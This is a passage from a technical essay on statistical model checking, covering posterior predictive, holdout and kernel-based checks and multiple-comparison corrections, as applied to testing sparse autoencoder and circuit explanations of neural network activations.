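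In the bus example, the commuter can safely use the March data both to estimate the rate of late days and to test, from their order, whether the days are independent. David Cox, quoted in *All Models Are False*, describes splitting the information in the data into a part that estimates the unknowns and a part that criticizes the model. If the days are independent and the rate is constant, the number of late days contains all the information about the rate. Given four late days in twenty, every arrangement of them is then equally likely, whatever the rate is. The four days are consecutive in 17 of the 4,845 possible arrangements, a probability of about 0.0035.

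Few explanation models separate so neatly, and statisticians have tried other repairs. In 2000, Bayarri and Berger proposed removing the statistic's own contribution from the posterior before drawing replicates. This gives calibrated p-values, but the calculation can be difficult and has to be redone for every statistic. Robins and his coauthors suggested comparing the p-value with the p-values of artificial datasets drawn from the fitted model. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) makes a similar comparison with datasets drawn from the prior. Both adjustments produce uniform p-values, but rescaling can't add information about the misfit if the original p-value contains none. Moran and colleagues show that in the bell-curve example the adjusted p-values are also uniform when the data are Cauchy, so a 5 percent check rejects the wrong model only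 5 percent of the time.

### Holding data out

Moran and colleagues therefore split the data. The model is fitted to one part, y_obs, and the replicates it generates are compared with the other part, y_new:

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

They prove that, for statistics that behave like averages, this p-value becomes uniform in large samples when the model is correct. Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same check in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. They also found that an earlier version by Moran's group was not calibrated, and the group replaced it.

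The posterior check can miss overfitting, as a regression example from Moran and colleagues shows. They simulated 50 observations that depend on 100 coefficients, five of them equal to 3.5 and the rest drawn from a standard normal distribution. They then fitted a ridge regression, in which a prior variance c controls how far each coefficient may stray from zero. When c is small, the coefficients stay near zero and the model passes both the posterior and holdout checks. When c is large, the model has enough freedom to fit the noise in all 50 observations, so its residuals on them look fine but it predicts new observations poorly. The holdout check rejects this overfitted model, while the posterior check and both adjusted versions do not. The posterior check's p-values cluster around 0.5 at every value of c. Box's prior check also rejects the model, but only at larger values of c.

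A linear probe with 2,048 weights and 1,000 labeled sentences to learn from is in a similar position. Moran and colleagues also tested a model closer to a sparse autoencoder. Their model describes each observation as a linear function of two hidden numbers plus noise, but the real relation was partly curved. The holdout check rejected the linear model in 63.2 percent of trials, while the posterior check rejected it in 12.6 percent.

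Holding data out does not make a check sensitive to everything. Suppose the model predicts the average value of the statistic correctly but gets its spread wrong, and let κ be the real spread divided by the predicted spread. In an example that Li and Huggins work out, the probability that a two-sided 5 percent check rejects the model approaches

2Φ(−1.96 / κ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below x. With κ = 1 this is 5 percent, as it should be. If the real spread is twice the predicted one, it is 33 percent, and if the real spread is half the predicted one, the check practically never rejects. More data doesn't help, because both spreads shrink together.

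A divided check splits the data into many groups, runs a separate holdout check in each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. The suggested number of groups is about N^0.49 for N observations in well-behaved models, so a million independent documents would make roughly 870 groups of 1,150. The divided check finds subtle faults that a single split misses, but each group has to be large enough to fit the model. In simulations with 5,000 observations, it rejected correct models too often when only a tenth of each group went to fitting or only a tenth to testing, and an even split worked best.

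The holdout check can also miss vague models. Moran and colleagues fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of word distributions, to 100,000 articles from the *New York Times*. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics, where it was overfitting, while the posterior check still gave a p-value near 0.5 at 1,000 topics. But the holdout check also passed models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues had seen this before with other models. A model that is too crude spreads its predictions widely, so real data rarely look extreme among its replicates. An English description that predicts hardly anything about a feature would pass for the same reason.

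### Gelman's reply

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argues that a posterior p-value stuck near 0.5 is not a fault, because the p-value is a probability. If it is 0.4, then under the fitted model, tomorrow's statistic has a 0.4 probability of exceeding today's. He assumes that all his models are false and would fail given enough data, so he wants to know where the fitted model's predictions differ from the data, not to reject models as often as possible.

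Gelman's example has one observation, y = 500, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean centers on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior p-value is 0.486, but adjusting it to be uniform under the prior gives 3 × 10⁻⁷. The adjusted value is so small because the observation conflicts with the prior, even though the prior has almost no influence on the result. The posterior for the mean centers on 499.95, a good estimate. In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), his short answer to the objection that posterior checks use the data twice is that the model fits some dimensions of the data almost automatically.

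Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) describe a linear model with 200 coefficients fitted to 250 observations. The sum of squared standardized residuals from the best fit is 80. A correct model would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so the classical test rejects the model. The posterior check that averages over the unknown coefficients compares 80 with a distribution that has the same mean but a standard deviation of 30, so 80 is not unusual. They suggest that an excess of 30 may not matter in practice when there are 250 observations.

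Checking a model against the data used to fit it may be reasonable if the model only has to describe similar data. The case for doing this is weaker for explanations of networks. Researchers often choose an explanation from many candidates because it fits some sample, so a good fit to that sample is guaranteed, and the interesting claim is about other inputs. New activations are also easy to collect, which removes the main practical argument for reusing old ones. Gelman's broader point still applies, though. A uniform p-value helps in interpreting a check, but it doesn't mean the check tested anything important.

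Gelman also gives an example that counts against the posterior check. In it, 990 of a dataset's 1,000 values are missing, and the researcher fills them in with draws from the model before testing whether the data are skewed. The model is very unlikely to fail this test, even if the ten real values are plainly skewed, because 99 percent of the "data" came from the model. He recommends avoiding discrepancies that depend heavily on imputed values. The codes of a sparse autoencoder are values of this kind.

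### Replicates from latent codes

Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, study models in which a hidden code z produces each observation x. They are interested in a common practice: fit the model with a simple prior over codes, discard the prior, and generate new data from the codes that the fitted model assigns to real observations. The distribution of those codes over the whole dataset is called the aggregated posterior. Their check splits the data in three:

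- a training set, which fits the model's parameters
- an aggregation set, which supplies the distribution of codes
- a holdout set, which the replicates have to resemble

To produce each artificial observation, the computer picks a random member of the aggregation set, draws a code for it, and decodes that code with fresh noise.

Probabilistic principal component analysis illustrates this. It has the same form as the autoencoder equation h = b + Wz + ε, except that b is zero and the codes follow a standard normal distribution in every direction. Each observation has ten numbers and each code has two. Each of 500 simulated datasets has 5,000 observations for training, 5,000 for aggregation and 1,000 held out, and the statistic is the overall average. When the real codes follow the assumed distribution, drawing codes from the prior and drawing them from the aggregated posterior both give roughly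 uniform p-values. When the real codes form two clusters, replicates from the prior almost always fail, but those from the aggregated posterior still pass, because the dictionary W is good enough even though the assumption about the codes is wrong.

They also test a shortcut that gives each observation in the aggregation set a replicate made from its own code. They prove that this check is miscalibrated even when the whole model is correct, except for statistics that the codes don't affect. Each observation's code barely changes between replicates, so the replicates' averages vary only because of noise and slight uncertainty about the codes. The average of a new sample of real data varies far more because the sample has new codes. In the example, the signal has a variance of 9 along each code direction and the noise has a variance of 0.1. For an average along one of these directions, their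 formula gives κ ≈ 9.5, so a nominal 5 percent check would reject the correct model about 84 percent of the time.

Comparing such replicates with the observations they came from has the opposite effect. The two agree because the encoder computed each code from the observation that the decoder then rebuilds. Dutta and Moran don't discuss sparse autoencoders, but their result suggests that reconstructing an activation from its own code measures how much information the code retains and is not a predictive check. An autoencoder that copied all 2,048 numbers of an activation into its code would reconstruct the activation perfectly without modeling how activations are distributed. Measuring reconstruction on held-out activations shows whether the dictionary overfitted the training set, but each code still comes from the activation it has to reproduce.

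To run an aggregated check on a sparse autoencoder, a researcher would train the dictionary on one set of documents, take codes from a second, decode them with noise, and compare the results with activations from a third. This could expose reconstructions whose norms are systematically too small. But the copying autoencoder would also pass, since its replicates would be real activations drawn at random. The check would not test claims about the codes themselves, which is true for any model that copies real codes.

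Dutta and Moran show that the check is calibrated only if the holdout set is small compared with the aggregation set, because with a large enough holdout set the check will detect chance peculiarities of the aggregated codes. For a statistic that is an average and depends mostly on the codes, a nominal 5 percent check rejects a correct model about 17 percent of the time if the two sets are equally large, and about 6 percent if the aggregation set is ten times larger. They also require the training set to be much larger than the holdout set, unless the replicates allow for uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Even then, in their experiments with variational autoencoders, which are neural networks of the same general kind, the p-values often clustered near 0 and 1.

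### Splitting a network's data

The proofs above assume that the held-out data are independent of the data used for fitting. A random split of tokens breaks this assumption badly. Neighboring tokens share a topic, an author and often a sentence, and in a language model the activation on one token depends partly on the tokens before it. If half the tokens of every contract go into each set, an explanation that fits the quirks of those contracts will pass. The researcher should remove near-copies, which are common in web text, and then assign each whole document to one set.

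An explanation model with a separate unknown number for each document is an exception. Li and Huggins distinguish splits across groups from splits within groups, and recommend choosing between them based on which part of the model is being tested. Suppose each contract has its own rate of feature activity. To test how activity behaves within a contract given its rate, the researcher can estimate the rate from one half of the contract and check the other half, as Moran and colleagues did with *New York Times* articles. To test how rates vary between contracts, the researcher needs contracts that were not used in fitting.

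Researchers often study a circuit on thousands of prompts made by putting different names and objects into a few sentence frames. If there are 20 frames with 500 prompts each, a random split puts every frame in both the development set and the held-out set, so the check only tests whether the explanation extends to new names and objects. Researchers have to hold out whole frames to test whether it extends to new ones.

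A researcher who revises an explanation after it fails a check has fitted it, if only loosely, to the held-out data, so that data no longer counts as held out for the new version. Suppose ten wrong versions each have an independent 10 percent chance of passing on a given held-out set. The chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent, and running the check again on the same set will not reveal the mistake. A fresh split would probably catch it. The researcher should therefore draw new documents after every revision and report the number of revisions.

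Repeated checks also make a correct explanation more likely to fail at least once. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) proposes a different kind of check, based on quantities that are independent and uniform if the model is correct, and controls the total error by "alpha spending". This method sets one error rate for the whole project and divides it among the successive checks. For example, the first check could use 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, halving each time, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. The same method works for holdout checks on fresh splits.

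Observations held out for testing cannot be used for fitting, so splitting the data reduces statistical power somewhat. The loss is serious mainly when a person has to label each example.

### How many observations is a document worth?

Keeping documents whole solves the problem of leakage between the sets, but the tokens inside the held-out set are still related. Suppose each document contributes m tokens, each token's value has variance σ², and any two tokens from the same document have correlation ρ. The variance of the document's total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the document's average:

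(σ² / m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is known in survey statistics as the design effect. It is the amount by which the correlation inflates the variance compared with independent tokens. If n is the total number of tokens, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Even a small correlation has a large effect when documents are long. If the rates of the invented contracts have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around 60 percent, then ρ is about 0.05. The table shows the effect of this correlation on a sample of 100,000 tokens. The last column gives the probability that a nominal 5 percent check on the overall rate rejects a correct explanation if tokens are independent in the replicates. This probability is 2Φ(−1.96/κ), since κ here is the square root of the design effect.

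| Held-out sample | Design effect | Effective sample size | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts, 1,000 tokens each | 50.95 | 1,963 | 78% |
| 1,000 contracts, 100 tokens each | 5.95 | 16,807 | 42% |
| 10,000 contracts, 10 tokens each | 1.45 | 68,966 | 10% |
| 100,000 contracts, 1 token each | 1 | 100,000 | 5% |

Taking more tokens from the same documents soon stops helping. With 100 contracts and a correlation of ρ = 0.05 within each contract, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.05 = 2,000, however long the contracts are. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents works better. Prompts built from templates can be worse. If 10,000 prompts come from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template, they carry about as much information as 66 independent prompts.

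The formula holds for averages over documents of equal length. It needs a separate estimate of ρ for each statistic, because a feature that tracks the topic of a text will be far more correlated within documents than one that tracks commas. For statistics the formula doesn't cover, the explanation model should generate whole documents, with their own rates and any dependence between neighboring tokens, so that the replicates vary as much as real documents do.

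## Choosing what to compare

A predictive check can only detect differences that its discrepancy statistic measures. Sparse autoencoders are usually scored by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that their reconstructions reproduce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations that were sums of 3,200 known directions, so the directions each design found could be compared with the true ones. Three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, which would normally count as fairly good, but they found almost none of the true directions, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design found 99.9 percent of the true directions.

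Even perfect reconstruction can leave the dictionary undetermined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction v, so that each equals av for some number a. Take a direction u perpendicular to v, choose an angle θ, and define two features:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

For positive a, giving both features a strength of a/(2 cos θ) reconstructs av exactly, because the u parts cancel. Two more features pointing the opposite way do the same for negative a. Every angle gives a different dictionary with zero reconstruction error. But the dictionaries differ in the squared error that remains after removing one of the two features. This error is a²/(4 cos² θ), which is a third of a² at 30 degrees and 8.3 times a² at 80 degrees.

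### General statistics

Some statistics apply to any model, whatever it claims. The held-out log-likelihood is the average log probability that the fitted model M̂ gives to n held-out observations:

ℓ = (1/n) Σ log p(y_i | M̂)

Researchers mostly use it to rank models, but it becomes a discrepancy statistic if they also compute it on replicates. It can miss a lot. Suppose an autoencoder model says that the leftover error ε is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in each of d directions. The log-likelihood of the errors is then

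ℓ = −(d/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/2σ²) · (average of ‖ε_i‖²)

Only the average squared length of the errors depends on the data, so errors that all pointed the same way would pass if that average were right. The log-likelihood of a whole activation is also hard to compute, because it requires summing over every code that could have produced the activation.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples. Let x₁, …, x_m be replicated activations and y₁, …, y_n real ones, and let the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²) measure how close two activations are, on a length scale s. Then

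MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(x_i, x_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(x_i, y_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(y_i, y_j)

This adds the average closeness within each set and subtracts twice the average closeness between the sets. With unlimited data and this kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is also the solution to a search. Among a large class of smooth functions, one has the greatest difference between its average on replicates and its average on real data, and the MMD is that difference. Up to scale, the function is

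w(x) = (1/m) Σ k(x, x_i) − (1/n) Σ k(x, y_j)

and statisticians call it the witness function. It is positive where the model produces too many activations and negative where it produces too few.

Lloyd and Ghahramani (*Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, 2015) proposed using the witness function to find where a model fails. They fitted a bell curve to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which include two extreme outliers. The check gave a p-value below 0.001. The witness function showed that the model put too little probability in the center and too much on either side, because the outliers had widened the curve. They then fitted the curve without the two outliers and checked it against all 66 measurements. The new curve makes the outliers practically impossible, but the p-value rose to about 0.5, because two points out of 66 hardly affect the MMD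 when the kernel is smooth.

The squared MMD may miss differences in features that are rarely active. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) considers data in which a fraction ε comes from a source that the model lacks. The squared MMD shrinks in proportion to ε², but the witness function shrinks only in proportion to ε. If one token in a hundred comes from the missing source, the squared MMD is a ten-thousandth of its full value and the witness function is a hundredth. The individual tokens where the witness function is most extreme may therefore be more informative than the overall score.

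The witness function is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so Lloyd and Ghahramani first used principal component analysis to reduce their data to the two directions of greatest variance. They then examined two older kinds of generative network trained on handwritten digits. Samples from the first kind looked fine, but the witness function peaked at digits of the wrong class, such as a 0 that the network had produced when asked for a 7. The second kind mostly got the classes right but produced "ghosted" digits that fade in and out. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) adjusts the kernel to make the test as powerful as possible, and the adjusted kernel also indicates which coordinates differ.

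A classifier can do the same job. The researcher trains it on one part of the data to tell real activations from replicated ones, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If f(x) is 1 when the classifier calls x real and 0 otherwise, and the two kinds are equally common, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ · (average of f on real data − average of f on replicates)

*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that the classifier serves as the witness function, and that a continuous output gives a more powerful test than a yes-or-no answer. If the two kinds of activations don't differ, the expected accuracy on 10,000 independent test activations is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so 52 percent would be clear evidence of a difference.

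These tests are good at finding faults that nobody anticipated. But they will almost certainly reject an autoencoder model, whether or not its dictionary directions are meaningful. If every replicate is a noiseless sum of exactly 50 of those directions, a good classifier should recognize nearly all the replicates. To learn which part of an explanation is wrong, a researcher needs statistics designed to test its individual claims.

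### A model case from genetics

Population geneticists use a latent-variable model, called the admixture model, that somewhat resembles a sparse autoencoder. It describes each person's genome as a mixture of K ancestral populations. For each of the two gene copies at each position, the model draws an ancestral population from that person's mixture, then draws a genetic variant according to how common each variant is in that population. After fitting the model, researchers often use the populations it finds to tell a story about human history.

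In *Posterior predictive checks to quantify lack-of-fit in admixture models*, Mimno, Blei and Engelhardt (2014) designed five statistics, each tied to an assumption or a use of the model. They applied the statistics to four datasets: 1,043 people from around the world, 1,387 Europeans, 74 people from 15 Indian tribal groups, and 61 African Americans together with European and Yoruba reference samples.

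| Statistic | Assumption or use | Where the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two people at positions with the same inferred ancestry | Variation within a population is as the model predicts | Europeans |
| Dependence between nearby positions | Positions are independent, given ancestry | All four, at short distances |
| Genetic differences between self-reported groups within an inferred population | K populations are enough | African Americans |
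| Uncertainty about which population a variant came from | The fit is as uncertain as the model implies | African Americans, most clearly |
| Strongest false link between a position and an invented trait | Correcting for ancestry removes false links | Europeans |

A failure in this table suggests what to change. The Europeans vary gradually across the continent, so Mimno and colleagues recommend replacing the discrete populations with a continuous model. For the worldwide sample, only the second statistic failed, and they suggest modeling the dependence between positions or using far fewer positions. For the African American data, they suspect that correlations between positions act like an extra population, which a model with K = 2 can't represent.

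The comparison with replicates also reversed some first impressions. In the African American data, self-reported groups differed more within the inferred populations than they did in the replicates, so the model fit less well than the small differences had suggested. The European data had very uncertain ancestry assignments, but so did their replicates, so that uncertainty was not a sign of a bad model. The fifth check failed for Europeans, but the correction still worked well enough in practice because all the false links were weak. Mimno and colleagues reused the fitted data and the inferred codes for their replicates, so their p-values would not be calibrated. They relied mainly on plots and standardized differences.

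Geneticists also sometimes check a model on different summary statistics from those used to fit it, as *Human-facilitated metapopulation dynamics in an emerging pest species, Cimex lectularius* does in its study of bedbugs. The same precaution applies to networks. Autoencoder training directly targets reconstruction error and sparsity, so these are the least informative statistics for a check.

### The claims of a sparse autoencoder

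The autoencoder model h = b + Wz + ε makes several claims that can fail separately.

| Claim | Statistic on held-out activations |
|---|---|
| How often features are active | Number of active features per token, by position in the text and by type of text |
| Which are active together | Counts for pairs of features on one token, and for one feature on successive tokens |
| The leftover error has no structure | How well a linear map predicts the error, and its size, from the activation |
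| Replicates affect later layers as real activations do | Change in the last layer after a replicate replaces or perturbs a real activation |

For the first three rows, the researcher has to pass replicates through the same encoder as real activations. An encoder makes mistakes, so a replicate drawn with 50 active features might have 46 after encoding. A researcher who compared the drawn codes with the encoded real ones would attribute those mistakes to the network.

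To write down the first two claims in full, one can start from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, who built a generator of artificial activations for testing autoencoders. Each feature i has a firing probability p_i. The generator draws one Gaussian number g_i per feature, with chosen correlations between features, and switches feature i on if

g_i > Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i)

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard Gaussian number stays below with probability q. This gives every feature the right rate while letting some fire together. Further rules make "golden retriever" fire only if "dog" does, and prevent "dog" and "bird" from firing together. The strength of an active feature comes from its own bell curve, with negative values set to zero. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length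 of the activations to a layer of Pythia-160m, but they chose most other settings to be plausible. Each setting is a claim that someone could check against a real network.

The autoencoder's training objective is a sum of separate terms for each token. If this sum is read as a log probability, it implies that codes on different tokens are independent and that the number of active features has the same distribution everywhere in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested these usually implicit assumptions by comparing language-model activations with an artificial signal whose statistical properties don't change over time. This is effectively a predictive check, though the paper doesn't call it one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the real activations grew steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. The preceding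 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance of an activation.

Temporal Feature Analysis revises the model, as Box would have recommended. It splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse new part, and assumes independence over time only for the new part.

The number of active features also depends on the kind of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that inputs unlike the training data need more active features and often leave a larger error. A check on web pages would therefore be weak evidence of how often features fire on other kinds of text, such as corrupted text.

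### Is the leftover error noise?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma and Llama language models, fitted linear maps on 150,000 of them, and tested the maps on the rest. A linear map from the activation alone predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and between 70 and 95 percent of the variance of its squared length.

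It is tempting to conclude from both results that the error has structure. But an activation includes its own error, so even pure noise is partly predictable from it. Let the noise have variance σ² in every direction, and let the dictionary's part Wz be independent of it, with variance s_j in direction j. The best linear map then predicts a share of the noise equal to

average over j of σ² / (s_j + σ²)

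If s_j is 9σ² in half of the directions and zero in the other half, the share is (0.1 + 1)/2, or 55 percent. So a figure of about half could arise even if the noise has no structure. A researcher would have to run the same regression on replicates to interpret it.

The result for the length is much stronger evidence. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of the codes, its squared length is uncorrelated with the activation, and a linear map should predict almost none of it. The linear map predicted 70 percent or more, which contradicts that model. However, Engels and colleagues split their data by token, with many tokens from each of 300 texts, so some of the accuracy may come from topics that the two parts share.

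They also found that large autoencoders do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. To explain this, they divide the error into two parts. The linearly predictable part probably contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. The remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, at least in the middle layers and at a fixed level of sparsity, and new autoencoders trained on it produced less interpretable features. Geneticists similarly look for structure in residuals. *African bushpigs exhibit porous species boundaries and appeared in Madagascar* reports correlations between the residuals of each pair of animals, because related animals or missing ancestral groups would make them correlated.

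SynthSAEBench also shows that reducing reconstruction error doesn't always produce better features. The Matching Pursuit design picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It reconstructed the artificial activations better than the other designs but didn't learn the true features. The Matryoshka design found the best features despite poor reconstruction.

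### Effects on later layers

The network itself can be used to compare activations, because later layers may respond to differences that no simple statistic captures. Engels and colleagues review the early experiments. In 2024 Gurnee replaced activations with their autoencoder reconstructions and found that this damaged the network's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up work, Heimersheim and Mendel, and Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction with the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. Gurnee's result is therefore evidence against a generative model whose noise is equally strong in every direction, and the follow-ups suggest that noise along the directions between real activations would fit better.

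Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested artificial activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved it toward a target in 100 steps, and recorded the step at which the last layer changed fastest. They did this 1,000 times for each of four kinds of target. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the recorded steps for each kind of target and the one for real targets.

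| Target | Average step of fastest change | Gap from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Gaussian draw with the real mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Features swapped for others that are active equally often | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Features swapped so that the angles between them also match | 43.5 | 0.11 |

The Gaussian draws would get an almost perfect Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances, yet they behaved least like real activations. The best imitation kept the strengths of a real code and matched how often its features fire and their angles to the strongest feature. So a random collection of features is a poor model of an activation, and relationships between features matter. Part of the last kind's advantage over the third came from its targets being closer to the starting point, and the gap narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues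 corrected for this.

The artificial activations did less well on a second test. Real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that small changes to them hardly affect the last layer. The plateaus around the artificial activations were less pronounced, even for the best imitation.

By 2026 there was a stronger competitor, a diffusion prior trained by Luo and colleagues. It raised the larger Llama model's loss by about a quarter as much as an autoencoder did. When they applied both methods to a chat-tuned version of the model without retraining, the loss rose by 0.09 with the diffusion prior and 0.22 with the autoencoder. Unlike Gurnee, they did not match the methods for the size of the change, so some of the difference may be because the prior made smaller changes.

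### Real data against real data

The first row of that table has a gap of 0 because it compares the real results with themselves. Two separate sets of 1,000 real results would differ by chance, typically by about 0.04 and by more than 0.06 one time in twenty. The best imitation's gap of 0.11 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with 0 implies.

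A baseline of this kind is available for any statistic. The researcher computes it on two disjoint samples of real data, which gives the value that a perfect model would get. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, do this for the Fréchet distance, which for two samples with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ is

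FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They trained diffusion priors like Luo and colleagues' on two versions of ESM-2, a network that models protein sequences, and divided each distance by the distance between two real samples. The same division works for the figures that Luo and colleagues published.

| Network | Real against real | Prior against real | Ratio |
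|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 1.07 | 2.58 | 2.4 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 318 | 1,227 | 3.9 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2.60 | 5.93 | 2.3 |

The raw distance for the prior is hundreds of times larger on the larger ESM-2 network than on the smaller one, but the ratios show that this is mostly due to the scale and number of dimensions of the activations. The ratios also change the comparison for sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions have a ratio of 9.0 on the smaller Llama model but only 2.7 on the larger one.

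The ratio also has weaknesses. As samples grow, the distance between two real samples shrinks toward zero, but an imperfect model's distance from real data does not. The ratio therefore rises with sample size and is only comparable between studies that use similar amounts of data. A single split is noisy too. For the smaller ESM-2 network, the distance between real samples was 0.96 in one set of runs and 1.07 in another. Repeating the split many times would show how much the baseline varies. The baseline will be too low if the two samples share documents, which Luo and colleagues avoided by taking one token per document.

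Dutta and Moran object that scores like the Fréchet distance don't directly test whether a model is consistent with the data. A ratio of 2.4 shows that the prior can be distinguished from real activations by its means and covariances, but not which of them are wrong.

### Correcting for many statistics

Each additional statistic gives a correct explanation another chance to fail. With 20 independent statistics and a 5 percent error rate for each, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. At the same error rate, testing the firing rate of every feature in an autoencoder with 16,000 features would produce about 800 false rejections.

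The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of statistics m. It keeps the chance of any false rejection below 5 percent, but for 16,000 features the threshold for each p-value becomes about 3 in a million. A p-value computed from R replicates can't be smaller than 1/(R + 1), so reaching that threshold would take about 320,000 replicates.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections to a chosen rate q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

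p_(k) ≤ k · q / m

and rejects the first k. Suppose five statistics have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. With q = 0.05 the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure rejects the first three, while Bonferroni's correction rejects only the first. Lloyd and Ghahramani used it to check four regression methods on 13 time series. Linear regression failed on eleven series, and the most flexible method failed on four.

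Bonferroni's correction is appropriate if a single failure would lead the researcher to abandon the explanation, because one false rejection would then be enough to abandon it wrongly. If the researcher will instead treat failures as leads to follow up, a few false ones do little harm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more suitable. However, its guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related, which is doubtful for features that exclude one another.

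A third option is to use replicates, which accounts for any dependence the model includes. The researcher standardizes each statistic by its mean and standard deviation across replicates, then compares the largest absolute value in the real data with the largest in each replicate. No further correction is needed, because the researcher selects the most extreme statistic in every replicate too. The MMD similarly takes a maximum over a whole class of functions.

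### Choosing the statistics in advance

Corrections for multiple comparisons only cover the statistics that the researcher counts. Someone who browses the test data, notices that a feature is unusually active after headings, and then tests its activity after headings has implicitly examined hundreds of patterns. Researchers can avoid this problem by exploring one part of the data and testing on another. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) automates this by learning the witness function on a training set and computing the difference in its averages on a separate test set, which controls false rejections. A person can do the same by looking at the tokens where the witness function is most extreme, turning the pattern into a simple statistic such as "activity after headings", and testing it on new documents.

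Language models can now propose such statistics. In *CriticAL* (2024), a language model receives a description of the dataset, including column names, and a symbolic representation of the scientific model. It writes several test statistics aimed at likely faults, and the system computes them on real data and on data simulated from the scientific model. The system then uses hypothesis tests to identify significant discrepancies. This is sensible because the language model may propose a useless statistic, but it does not determine whether the scientific model passes the test. For an autoencoder feature, the input could be the feature's English label and its assumed rates.

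*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses the method in a loop that develops models of human cognition. A critic agent, which is instructed not to propose a new model, looks for significant ways in which the current best model fails to reproduce people's responses. Other agents use the list of failures to write the next round of candidate models.

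Such a loop can go through more revisions in a day than a research group does in a year, so it could quickly exhaust a fixed test set. The critic also runs posterior predictive checks, which reuse the data the model was fitted to. Collecting new human responses for every round would be expensive, but for a neural network the loop could draw new documents each time, provided the critic chooses its statistics before the network runs on them.

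## Testing predicted interventions and behavior on new inputs

Most of the checks so far use activations and outputs from the network when nobody intervenes on it. An explanation of a mechanism also predicts the effects of interventions, and ordinary data can leave those predictions untested.

A small network similar to an example in Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this. The network reads three digits. Node A is 1 if the first digit is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and nodes B and C do the same for the second and third digits. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, and C has no effect on it. In the available data, the third digit always equals the first, so A and C always agree. One explanation is that the output depends on A and B, and a rival explanation is that it depends on C and B. Both imply the same distribution of activations and outputs, so no discrepancy statistic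 can separate them on these data, however many such inputs the researcher collects.

An intervention distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose the first two digits are independent and each is equally likely to be any of the ten values. Among inputs where C happens to be 0, the output is 1 in 60 percent of cases, because A is then also 0 and only B can make the output 1. If the researcher instead sets C to 0, A keeps its value and the output is 1 in 84 percent of cases. Statisticians write these two quantities as P(output = 1 | C = 0) and P(output = 1 | do(C = 0)). The rival explanation predicts 60 percent for both.

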